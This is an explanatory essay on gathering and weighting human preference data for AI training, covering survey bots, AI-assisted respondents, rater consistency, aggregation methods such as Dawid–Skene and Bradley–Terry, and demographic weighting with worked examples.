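People who click at random pull a result towards 50%, but someone who wants a particular answer can push it much further. In October 2023, the British government asked the public about its plans to restrict smoking and vaping. Anyone with the link could reply. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the government received 118,756 responses and removed 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots.

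Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore later obtained some details through a freedom of information request and published them in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises their paper, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives more figures. All but two of the flagged responses answered exactly three questions, and over 99.9% of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. With the flagged responses included, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but without them 79.6% were in favour.

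A much smaller attack would have been enough. When 79.6% of real respondents support something, adding 59 fake opposing answers for every 100 real ones lowers support to half.

The government found these responses without attention checks. They didn't follow the path a person would have taken through the form, many were duplicates, and they came at high speed from a few IP addresses. None contained any written comments, although the form had 27 boxes for them. The health department hasn't disclosed its exact methods and refused to release the metadata, so Maani and Gilmore couldn't check how it classified the responses. They also couldn't tell who had sent them. *The Guardian* described the bots as AI, but Maani and Gilmore don't say what software produced the responses, and a simple script could have produced them.

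Ireland held a consultation on vaping at about the same time and received 15,821 responses. According to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024), the health department had collected no identifying information, so it couldn't identify any response as fraudulent. It accepted responses from everyone who ticked "resident of Ireland". A developer who publishes an open survey link should decide what to record before the first answer arrives, because nobody can recover IP addresses or timings afterwards. Developers need the same records for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and public voting sites.

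### What a strict check costs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents are careless and 950 are honest. A check that catches 90% of careless people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will remove 45 careless people and about 48 honest ones, so more than half of the people it removes will be honest.

The remaining data are still cleaner, since only about 0.5% of the respondents are now careless instead of 5%. Losing 48 honest respondents at random would do little harm, but a check may flag some kinds of people more than others. Suppose 200 of the honest respondents speak English as a second language, and the check wrongly flags 30 of them but only 18 of the other 750. Suppose also that 70% of the second-language speakers prefer response A, which uses simpler words, compared with 40% of the others.

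| | True share | With no check | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people who prefer A | 46.3% | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| A view held by 2% of both groups | 2.0% | 4.4% | 2.3% |

The check removes almost all of the error for the rare view. It triples the error for the close preference, but only from 0.2 points to 0.6. A developer can therefore use a strict check to estimate how many people had a rare, serious experience and a lenient one to measure ordinary preferences.

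Combining checks helps if the developer removes only people who fail more than one. With two independent checks of this quality, 81% of careless people fail both, but only 0.25% of honest people do, which is about two of the 950. A developer who removes anyone who fails any one of five such checks would lose 23% of honest people. Real checks aren't fully independent, because a tired person may fail several in a row, so the improvement will be smaller.

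Another option is to keep everyone and correct the totals. If 4% of respondents choose the passport answer to the question about eggs, about 8% are probably clicking at random, because the other half got it right by luck. Reversing the formula at the start of this section then gives the true share:

true share = (reported share − 0.04) / 0.92

The correction changes a reported 68.4% to 70% and a reported 5.8% to 2%. It fails if careless respondents favour one option, and it leaves their answers in the training data, so it is more useful for published percentages than for reward models.

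The developer should set any rule for removing respondents before looking at anyone's preferences, then report the result with and without the removed respondents. If the two results differ by more than a point or two, it is worth finding out who was removed. It is also fair to pay the removed respondents, as Xu and Malkin did with everyone they suspected, because a check like this one is wrong about half the time.

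### Can AI agents take surveys unnoticed?

An attention check tests whether a respondent can follow an instruction, which software can now do. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reported that an AI agent that completes surveys by itself passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

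In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that agents' ability to complete surveys does not show how common they are among respondents. An agent can complete a survey when its owner hands it the link, they say, but taking surveys regularly on a good panel is much harder. Companies like Prolific and CloudResearch keep a long record of each member's behaviour and devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys, so an agent would need an account with a believable history. They also distinguish both kinds of agent from a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, which is easier to do and needs different remedies. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

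The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that rushing through surveys to collect the fee is probably still the most common form of fraud. The main disagreement is about detection. Westwood thinks a good AI agent may be practically impossible to detect outside narrow situations. If so, studies of how common agents are will miss the best ones.

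Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tried to count AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Those flagged on MTurk were probably old-fashioned scripts rather than AI agents, because their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Three chatbots that the researchers tested on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Differences in quality between people on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents did.

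Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study and built the detection tool. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, and a third once advised it. Westwood objects that nobody can verify the result, because Prolific has not let outside researchers use the tool. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood hasn't released his code. Outsiders therefore can't fully check either side's main evidence.

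In a trial, Prolific's tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human surveys, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. The 1% flagged on most platforms could therefore all be people. The trial used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent made by Prolific, so it is weaker evidence that the tool would catch an agent someone else had designed to avoid it.

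### Why the estimates differ

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher figures. They developed tests that distinguished three AI agents from people whose identity they had verified, then gave them to respondents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, including 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk. Among people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed.

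People can also fail a test for AI. If 2.4% of people fail wherever they take the test and agents always fail, about 4% of the Prolific respondents were agents. But people at home are probably less attentive than people taking part in person, so more of them may fail. In a 2022 paper, Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of their MTurk responses came from people, partly because they assumed that failed attention checks meant bots. Litman's video calls are a reason to doubt that assumption.

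Other studies counted people who got help from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin gave a survey about drones to 250 people in the summer of 2025. They used rules on copying and pasting, together with people's own admissions, and classified 8% of Prolific respondents and 84% of MTurk respondents as having used AI in the standard five-minute version. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 19%. They flagged only one of 50 people in a ten-minute version.

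Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had the most direct evidence of how often people use ChatGPT to answer surveys. They asked people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records too, and 408 provided usable ones. By matching the times, they could see what each person had asked ChatGPT while taking a survey. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT's reply had supplied any part of an answer. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1.0% had such help, and that share didn't rise over time.

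| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as agents by Prolific's tool | 11–16% on MTurk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Respondents who failed tests for AI | 6% to 41%, depending on the platform |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents who pasted in outside text or admitted using AI | 8% on Prolific, 84% on MTurk |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% on Prolific |
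| Sehgal and colleagues | Workers who had ever had such help | 68% on Prolific |

The last two rows come from the same people. They had taken about 1,750 surveys each on average, so even someone who rarely asked ChatGPT for help was likely to have done so at least once. 21 people, or 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, with about 217 each. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven. Without the 21, the share of submissions that were assisted falls from 1.0% to 0.4%.

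The type of task also matters. Xu and Malkin's survey had several written questions, which are tempting to answer with AI, while Sehgal and colleagues covered every kind of study on Prolific. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) rates text-heavy tasks as the highest risk. A preference survey with long responses and written explanations is text-heavy, so a developer should expect more than 1%.

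Sehgal and colleagues' figure could be too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. They studied only people who used ChatGPT at least once a week, which probably raises it. But three-quarters of them also used other chatbots, and the researchers had no records of that use. Some heavy users may also have declined to donate their records, although those who declined had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

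Asking people about their own AI use gives a much lower figure than observing it. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. About 63% of workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those have used it to help with a study, as in the donated histories, the true figure is at least 43%. Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, because the estimate was still only 14% with a method that hid individual answers. Some people may have forgotten a single question they asked two years ago, or may not have counted it as help.

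### What AI answers do to preference data

Chatbots tend to give similar answers to one another, so they distort results differently from random clicks. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A and any chatbot would choose it too. If chatbots supply 1% of the answers, the survey will show 70.3% preferring A. If they supply 10%, it will show 73%, and if they supply 84%, the figure for MTurk, it would show 95%. The chatbots would make the minority preference look rarer than it is, whereas random clicking would make it look more common. A reward model trained on these answers would partly learn which responses chatbots choose.

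AI-assisted answers are a small problem at the rates found on Prolific, but people also use AI to answer questions of taste. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55% of the assisted submissions included AI-supplied content for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference. More than half involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Prolific's optional detector for AI help checks only open-ended answers, so it would not examine a choice between two responses.

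Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users wrote longer answers that were more alike. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11% of the suspected AI users wanted it deleted, compared with 30% of the other respondents. The suspected AI users also did worse on a comprehension question, which 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. But 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from MTurk, and 145 of the 153 other respondents came from Prolific, so much of the difference between the groups may be due to the platforms.

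Some help from AI is harmless. Someone who writes in a second language may ask a chatbot to correct their grammar, and the opinion is still theirs. Xu and Malkin couldn't distinguish such answers from ones a chatbot had invented. The simplest solution is to tell people what the survey allows, for instance that they may use AI to translate or correct an explanation but not to choose between the responses.

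### Reducing AI use

Xu and Malkin tested several ways to discourage or detect AI use:

- **Asking people not to use it.** None of the 50 Prolific respondents who saw this request was flagged, compared with four of 50 who didn't see it. The difference could be chance, but the request costs nothing.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** They tried this on MTurk, where AI use appeared to fall. But 29% of respondents gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies, and at least 27% may have used AI anyway. A developer learns more by allowing pasting and recording it.
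- **Asking at the end whether they used AI.** On MTurk, 39% of respondents said yes. On Prolific nobody did, including the five people whose pasting had looked suspicious.
- **Counting switches to another browser tab.** This classified 80% of respondents correctly, but assuming that nobody used AI would have been right 77% of the time.
- **Looking for speed.** Suspected AI users took about ten minutes at the median and the others about six. The difference could be chance, but a check for fast answers would clearly have missed most of them.
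- **Addressing the agent directly.** When the researchers had agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity take surveys, the agents often identified themselves as AI or refused to continue. A question asking whether the respondent is an AI should therefore catch some ordinary agents, though not one whose owner wants it to lie.

Respondents also answered the question "What's the shape of a red ball?" Most people wrote "round" or "circle", while 80% of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical". More than one word was used by 41% of the suspected AI users and 6% of the others. Answer length therefore looks like a useful signal, except where AI use is rare. If ten of 1,000 respondents use AI, removing everyone who writes more than one word would catch about four of them and remove about 60 other people.

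Workers risk almost no pay by using AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved payment for 99.6% of submissions with AI help and 99.7% of those without it. They also paid for all 60 submissions in which the worker had used ChatGPT despite visible instructions not to use AI. Refusing payment more often would deny pay to many honest people, because the checks are unreliable for a single survey.

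Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record over many studies, which makes sense when so few people account for most of the problem. A developer who surveys the same panel repeatedly can do this too. It could use the check that catches 90% of bad respondents and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and remove only people who fail it in at least three of five surveys. If each result is independent, this rule catches 99% of people who are careless every time and wrongly removes about one honest person in 900. But the results aren't independent for an honest person who dictates every answer, because they fail the typing check every time, so the three failures should come from different kinds of check.

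## Weighting and combining answers for training

After a developer removes careless and automated answers, the remaining respondents will still disagree, partly because some make mistakes and partly because they want different things. The developer wants to remove the mistakes and keep the sincere preferences, but the two look identical in the data.

### Asking the same person twice

Someone who sincerely prefers response B to response A should choose it again a week later, while someone who chose it by accident may not. A developer can therefore estimate how much disagreement is real by repeating some of the questions. Let s be how often people repeat their own answer, and b how often two different people agree. If everyone wanted the same thing, s and b would be equal, because another person's errors are no worse than one's own. Any gap between them comes from real differences, although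 errors make it look smaller. If there are two options and everyone makes errors at the same rate, the correction is:

share of pairs of people who really differ = (s − b) / (2s − 1)

For example, if people repeat their own answer 82% of the time and two people agree 55% of the time, about 42% of pairs truly hold different opinions. A true 70 to 30 split would produce that rate (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42).

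Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 American crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. They chose texts on which earlier labellers had disagreed. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, and two people agreed 66.7% of the time. On the 50 tweets that people judged offensive or not, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%. About 32% of pairs gave different labels for these tweets, but by the formula only about 12% really differed. With so few tweets, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 25%.

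People are also inconsistent when they compare AI responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". This difference could be chance in a sample this small, but the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. Training only on strong preferences gives people with strong opinions more influence.

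A repeated question has to come late enough for people to have forgotten their first answer. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval grew, from minutes to days in one and from a week to a month in the other. It also helps to swap the two responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting repeated labels in an archive of more than 80,000 on computational linguistics.

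They suggest reading the two kinds of agreement together:

| | People agree with each other | People disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each person repeats their answer | The question is straightforward | Tastes or values differ |
| People change their answers | Rare, perhaps a shared error or a change in society's values | The question is ambiguous or hard, or people answered badly |

The table is sensible, but it failed its first test. Two researchers sorted the texts into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous ones, and their categories showed no clear relation to the agreement figures. They also hardly agreed with each other on two of the four tasks. A developer can use the table to choose which questions to look at, but still has to read them.

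Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many answers reflect no preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. In a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who repeats this should also remove the same number of raters at random for comparison, because that will change some close verdicts too.

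Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or down-weight answers from people with no real preference. They would treat preferences that people make up on the spot as weak evidence, and fix the survey if its design caused the answer. But repeating a question doesn't reveal every problem. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently while answering different questions, so the developer has to ask them what they meant.

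### Measuring agreement when everyone sees different questions

Cohen's kappa compares two people who have coded the same comments. A preference survey may have 1,000 respondents who each see 20 of 500 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha works in this case, because it allows any number of people and any pattern of missing answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The scale is the same as kappa's. Here is a small example with three respondents, one of whom skipped the last question:

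| Question | Answers | Pairs of answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | A, A, B | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | B, B, B | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | A, B | 1 of 1 |

1. Average the last column, counting each question in proportion to its number of answers: (3 × 0 + 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 11 = 0.36.
2. Put all 11 answers together, six A's and five B's, and work out how often two drawn at random would differ: 2 × 6 × 5 / (11 × 10) = 0.55.
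3. Divide and subtract from 1: alpha = 1 − 0.36 / 0.55 = 0.33.

For slider ratings, the same formula counts a difference between 80 and 75 as smaller than one between 80 and 10.

James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* against reading agreement scores with fixed labels like "moderate" or "substantial", because the scores depend on the task and on how common each answer is. These labels can be badly wrong for preference surveys. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in every pair, everyone answers carefully, and the software randomises which response is called A. Two people will disagree 42% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is only 0.16. With a 60/40 split it would be 0.04. Scores this low could be mistaken for signs of a failed survey, although here they result from real differences in preference.

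*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 text-coding studies. Alpha, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.61 among human coders in the seven studies with better agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. A developer whose survey has a low alpha should repeat some questions before blaming the respondents.

### Dawid–Skene and the single right answer

When a question does have a right answer, the simplest way to combine several people's answers is a majority vote. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that this works well when most people are accurate and about equally so. If some are much better than others, a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 usually does better. It estimates the answers and everyone's accuracy at the same time, without a key. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people for signs such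 as boredom, describes the procedure in steps like these:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for instance by majority vote.
2. Work out how often each person gives each wrong answer, taking the guesses as correct.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more say to people with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says a comment contains a complaint, and the other two say it doesn't. If half of all comments contain complaints, the odds that the comment contains one are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6), or 4 to 1. The more accurate person's answer prevails over the other two, which is what a developer wants when coding comments.

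The same reasoning goes wrong with matters of taste. Suppose 30% of respondents like religious language and the rest don't, and half of the questions depend on that preference. The 30% will agree with the majority only on the other half, so the method will estimate that they are right 50% of the time. It will then treat all their answers as random and ignore them. If a group disagreed with the majority more than half the time, the method would count each of its votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

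*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) shows that Dawid–Skene in effect treated real differences of opinion as incompetence in two sets of safety ratings, where dozens of people judged each item safe or unsafe. The model assigned a probability above 99% to its answer on 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other. It also estimated that when an item was truly safe, people said so only 50% to 61% of the time.

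With ten ratings per item in the second set, plain percentages were much closer than Dawid–Skene's estimates to the full panel's answers. On one standard measure, Dawid–Skene's error was 13 times as large. Kohli concedes that this comparison assumes the full panel's split is the right target. Anyone who thinks each item is either safe or unsafe could reply that the method worked as intended. That reply is reasonable for instructions on mixing chemicals, but much weaker for a rude joke.

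*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a compromise that allows each group of people its own right answer. The method still rates people as careless if they often differ from their own group, but not if they differ only from other groups. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, older methods lost the minority's view more often as the groups disagreed on more questions, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of how careful each person was correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for a similar method without groups.

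NUTMEG still needs enough answers from the minority. If five people drawn at random answer each question, about a third of questions (0.8⁵) would have no answers from a 20% minority. The method also assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they tried, which is false for groups such as women or Catholics.

### What a reward model does with a 60/40 split

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 60% of respondents prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. The difference in reward is small, reflecting the slight preference, but the next stage of training can still lead the AI system to favour responses like A almost every time.

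Suppose the language model is equally likely to write A or B before training. The best model under the usual penalty has odds of e^(gap/β) in favour of A, where β controls how far the model may drift. If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the model writes A 60% of the time, matching the public. Developers usually set β lower, which allows much more drift. With a β of 0.1, which Sana and colleagues used in their experiments, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it pushes the model towards it.

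At that setting, a model trained on a 60% majority behaves almost exactly like one trained on a 90% majority, so the 40% who prefer B will rarely get it.

Opposite preferences can also cancel out. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes 60 simulated raters in three equal groups, which favour concise, detailed and technical responses respectively. If only the first two groups voted, and each picked its favourite length 85% of the time, the combined vote between a short response and a long one would be 50/50. The reward model would then learn that length doesn't matter, although everyone in both groups cares about it.

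### Combining more than two responses

With three or more responses, the result also depends on the rule for combining people's rankings. Suppose 100 people rank three replies to "I'm struggling with a loss":

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Religious | Neutral | Secular |
| 35 | Secular | Neutral | Religious |
| 25 | Neutral | Secular | Religious |

Under plurality voting, the religious reply wins with 40 first choices, though the other 60 people rank it last. Copeland's rule counts how many one-to-one contests each reply wins. The neutral reply wins under this rule because it beats the religious reply by 60 to 40 and the secular reply by 65 to 35. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The neutral reply wins again, with 125 points against 95 for the secular reply and 80 for the religious one. If every pair appears equally often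 in the data, Bradley–Terry scores rank the replies in the same order as the Borda count.

Many surveys record only each person's favourite reply, as Zhang and colleagues did for *Community Alignment*. In this example, the 35 people who chose the secular reply would provide no comparison between the other two. The religious reply would therefore beat the neutral one by 40 to 25 in the training data, even though more people prefer the neutral one. Asking for a full ranking or using sliders avoids this.

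### Weighting a lopsided sample

All of these rules assume that the respondents represent the population. Suppose 70% of a survey's 1,000 respondents are under 35, compared with 40% of the population. Among people under 35, 60% prefer response A, and among older people 40% do.

| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Support for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% |
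| Share of population | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48% |
| Weight | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 | |

Each weight is an age group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.16 in favour of A without weights and 0.08 in favour of B with them. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best model would write A 83% of the time without weights and 31% of the time with them.

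Weighting costs accuracy, because the result now depends heavily on 300 older people. The design effect, in a common approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish, measures this cost:

design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

Here it is 1,000 × (700 × 0.57² + 300 × 2²) / 1,000², or 1.43. Dividing 1,000 by 1.43 gives an effective sample size of 700. This figure accounts only for the extra random error from unequal weights, whereas the one calculated from Meng's identity measured bias.

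The unweighted result, 54% for A with a margin of error of 3.1 points, would have looked like clear evidence that most people prefer A. The weighted result is 48% for A, and with 700 effective answers its margin of error is about 3.7 points, so it doesn't show that most people prefer either A or B.

Eckman and colleagues list two alternatives to weighting: recruiting a more varied group of labellers and training labellers to be consistent. Only the first suits a survey of people's tastes, and it is better than weighting if there is still time to recruit.

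### Raking for several traits

Most samples are unbalanced in more than one way. Raking can correct for several traits using only the population totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample matches the totals for all of them. Calculating a weight for every combination of traits would require population figures that may not exist, and seven traits with four categories each have 16,384 combinations, most of which would contain no respondents.

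Suppose 60% of the same 1,000 respondents are graduates, compared with 30% of the population. The table shows how many people each group counts for after each step.

| Group | Respondents | After matching age | After matching education | Final count | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 400 | 229 | 109 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Young non-graduates | 300 | 171 | 323 | 300 | 1 |
| Older graduates | 200 | 400 | 191 | 200 | 1 |
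| Older non-graduates | 100 | 200 | 377 | 400 | 4 |

Matching education upsets the age balance slightly, since young people now count for 432 instead of 400. Another round or two corrects this.

The design effect is now 2.1, so the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 470 unweighted ones. The 100 older non-graduates account for 40% of the weighted result, and a few odd answers among them could decide it. Developers often cap the largest weights for this reason, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable.

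Weighting should therefore include a trait only if doing so reduces bias. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* that this requires the trait to be related to people's answers. If young and old people liked response A equally, weighting by age would still cut the effective sample to 700 without reducing bias.

### Putting the weights into training

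The most direct method is to multiply the loss for each comparison by the respondent's weight. People who gave many comparisons would still have more influence, so the developer first averages each person's losses:

total loss = sum of (weight × that person's average loss) / sum of weights

In both the reward-model loss and the DPO loss, a young person's mistakes then count 0.57 times and an older person's count twice.

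PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, copies answers from under-represented groups instead, so it works with training software that doesn't accept weights. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a tweet with six labels from one type of person and three from another, where each type makes up half of the population:

1. Divide each population share by its sample share. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5.
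2. Multiply both by a constant so that they are close to whole numbers. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2.
3. Round, and include each label that many times. The three labels from the second type now appear twice, making six of each.

The constant affects both the rounding error and the size of the dataset. In the example with two age groups, multiplying the weights by 1.75 gives 1 and 3.5. Rounding 3.5 up to 4 would make older people 63% of the data instead of 60%. Multiplying by 3.5 gives exactly 2 and 7, but the dataset grows from 1,000 records to 3,500. The copies add no information, so the effective sample size is still 700. All copies should stay in the training data, because a copy in the test data would let the model score well by memorising it.

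Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated labellers, half of them more inclined than the rest to find a tweet offensive. When one type was under-represented, models gave worse estimates of how many people would be offended, and the errors grew as the difference between the two types increased. Duplicating labels from the under-represented type brought the estimates back to about the level of a model trained on a representative group. The models' yes-or-no predictions hardly changed in any version, because most tweets weren't close enough to an even split for the imbalance to change the majority label. A developer who checks only whether a reward model picks the preferred answer could miss the same problem.

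PAIR didn't help with hate speech, which was rare in the data, but the results were more promising on tweets that people disagreed about. The test was also easy, because the simulated labellers differed only by type and the researchers knew each one's type. Real respondents differ in other ways too, and their types are harder to determine.

### Choosing a panel by lottery

Democratic Preference Optimization borrows its method from citizens' assemblies, which choose ordinary people by lottery within quotas. Sana and colleagues applied it to PRISM's raters in February 2026:

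1. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each quota applied to one trait at a time, with a tolerance of a tenth of the target.
2. They looked for the largest panel that could meet all the quotas, which had 145 people.
3. Many different panels of 145 would qualify, so an algorithm gave each one a chance of being drawn. It made the smallest chance of any rater as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.
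4. They trained one model on a single panel drawn from this lottery, and another on everyone, weighted by their chance of selection.

Let L_i be the average loss on person i's comparisons and π_i that person's chance of selection. The two versions minimise:

hard-panel loss = (1 / 145) × sum of L_i over the 145 people drawn

soft-panel loss = (1 / 145) × sum of π_i × L_i over everyone

The soft-panel loss is the average of the hard-panel loss over all possible draws. Someone with a 20% chance of selection appears in a fifth of the draws, so their loss has a weight of 0.2. Everyone's chances of selection add up to 145 because every panel has 145 seats.

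To evaluate the models, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses in the public constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times, with the order shuffled. The comparison included the untrained model, one trained on all of PRISM without weights, and one trained on PRISM's own representative American sample. The last column gives each model's average Borda score, which is the number of the other four models it beat.

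| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Other models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | 1.49 |

Five other ways of combining the rankings, including Copeland's rule and Bradley–Terry scores, gave the same order, as did smaller models. In direct comparisons, the hard panel beat unweighted PRISM 61.8% of the time, while the soft panel beat it only 52.0% of the time.

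The large gap between Sana and colleagues' two methods counts against their conclusion that representative panels bring models closer to the public's values. Both methods aim at the same population, and the soft panel has ten times as much data, so it should have done about as well if representativeness were the main cause of the improvement. The soft panel's gain of two percentage points is probably the better estimate of the effect of demographic balance, though part of that gain may come from giving each rater equal influence before weighting.

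Something else must explain most of the hard panel's lead. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full PRISM model trained on each one twice. The researchers retrained the models for the two small datasets with fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as the others', and the models still ranked in the same order. That makes overtraining a less likely cause, but the lead could still be due to luck in who was drawn for the panel. The researchers drew only one panel, and their margins of error cover only variation in the rankings. Training on ten different panels would show how much the result depends on the 145 people.

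The "American" panel was also drawn from raters in several countries. Only 56 of the 145 took part from the United States, and 27 were from Britain. The quotas did not include country, so a British Protestant of the right age could fill an American's place. This panel still did better than PRISM's American sample on principles written by Americans. Perhaps country matters little for clauses such as being respectful, or the test mostly measures something other than American values.

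For existing data, the weighted loss is the safest choice because it uses everyone's answers and doesn't depend on one random draw. A lottery makes more sense before the survey, when the developer can draw a balanced panel from people who have completed a short profile and pay only the panel for the long task.

### When weights fail

Weights rely on what people say about themselves, and Pew's work on opt-in panels shows how unreliable those answers can be. Suppose 60 of the 300 respondents who said they were over 35 are really younger and share younger people's tastes. Support for A in the "older" group rises from 40% to 44%, and the weighted total rises from 48% to 50.4%. A regains its majority because the weights have doubled the influence of the people who gave a false age.

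Weights also assume that the respondents in each group resemble everyone else in it. Suppose half of older people never take online surveys, and only 30% of that half prefer A. True support is then 35% among older people and 45% in the whole population. The weighted estimate will still be 48%, no matter how many older volunteers take the survey. Weighting also failed to recover the differences between groups in Stagnaro and colleagues' less representative samples.

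### One answer for everyone, or several?

The best argument for majority rule is that some behaviour has to be the same for everybody. A model can't help some users stalk someone and refuse others, depending on their tastes. Majority rule also gives each person one vote, lets outsiders check the count, and doesn't require anyone to disclose their age or religion to be treated properly.

It also avoids stereotypes. In the weighted example, a single model that always writes B suits 52% of the population, while a model that gives A to the young and B to everyone else suits 60%. That gain of eight percentage points requires asking everyone's age, and the model still guesses wrong for the 40% of each group who disagree with their group's majority.

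The best argument for preserving differences in people's answers is that, under majority rule, the same people can lose every time. If members of a religious minority of 40% agree with each other on 20 contested questions, they lose on all 20, and a model trained on the results will give the majority's answer almost every time, even though the split was narrow. Sometimes there is no need to choose between answers. If one person wants a reply that mentions God and another doesn't, a chatbot can write a different reply for each.

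One way to preserve such differences is to train a separate model for each country, as *PALMs* (2026) does for the five countries in *Community Alignment*. But Zhang and colleagues found people with widely differing values in each of those countries, so a national model would have the same majority problem within its country.

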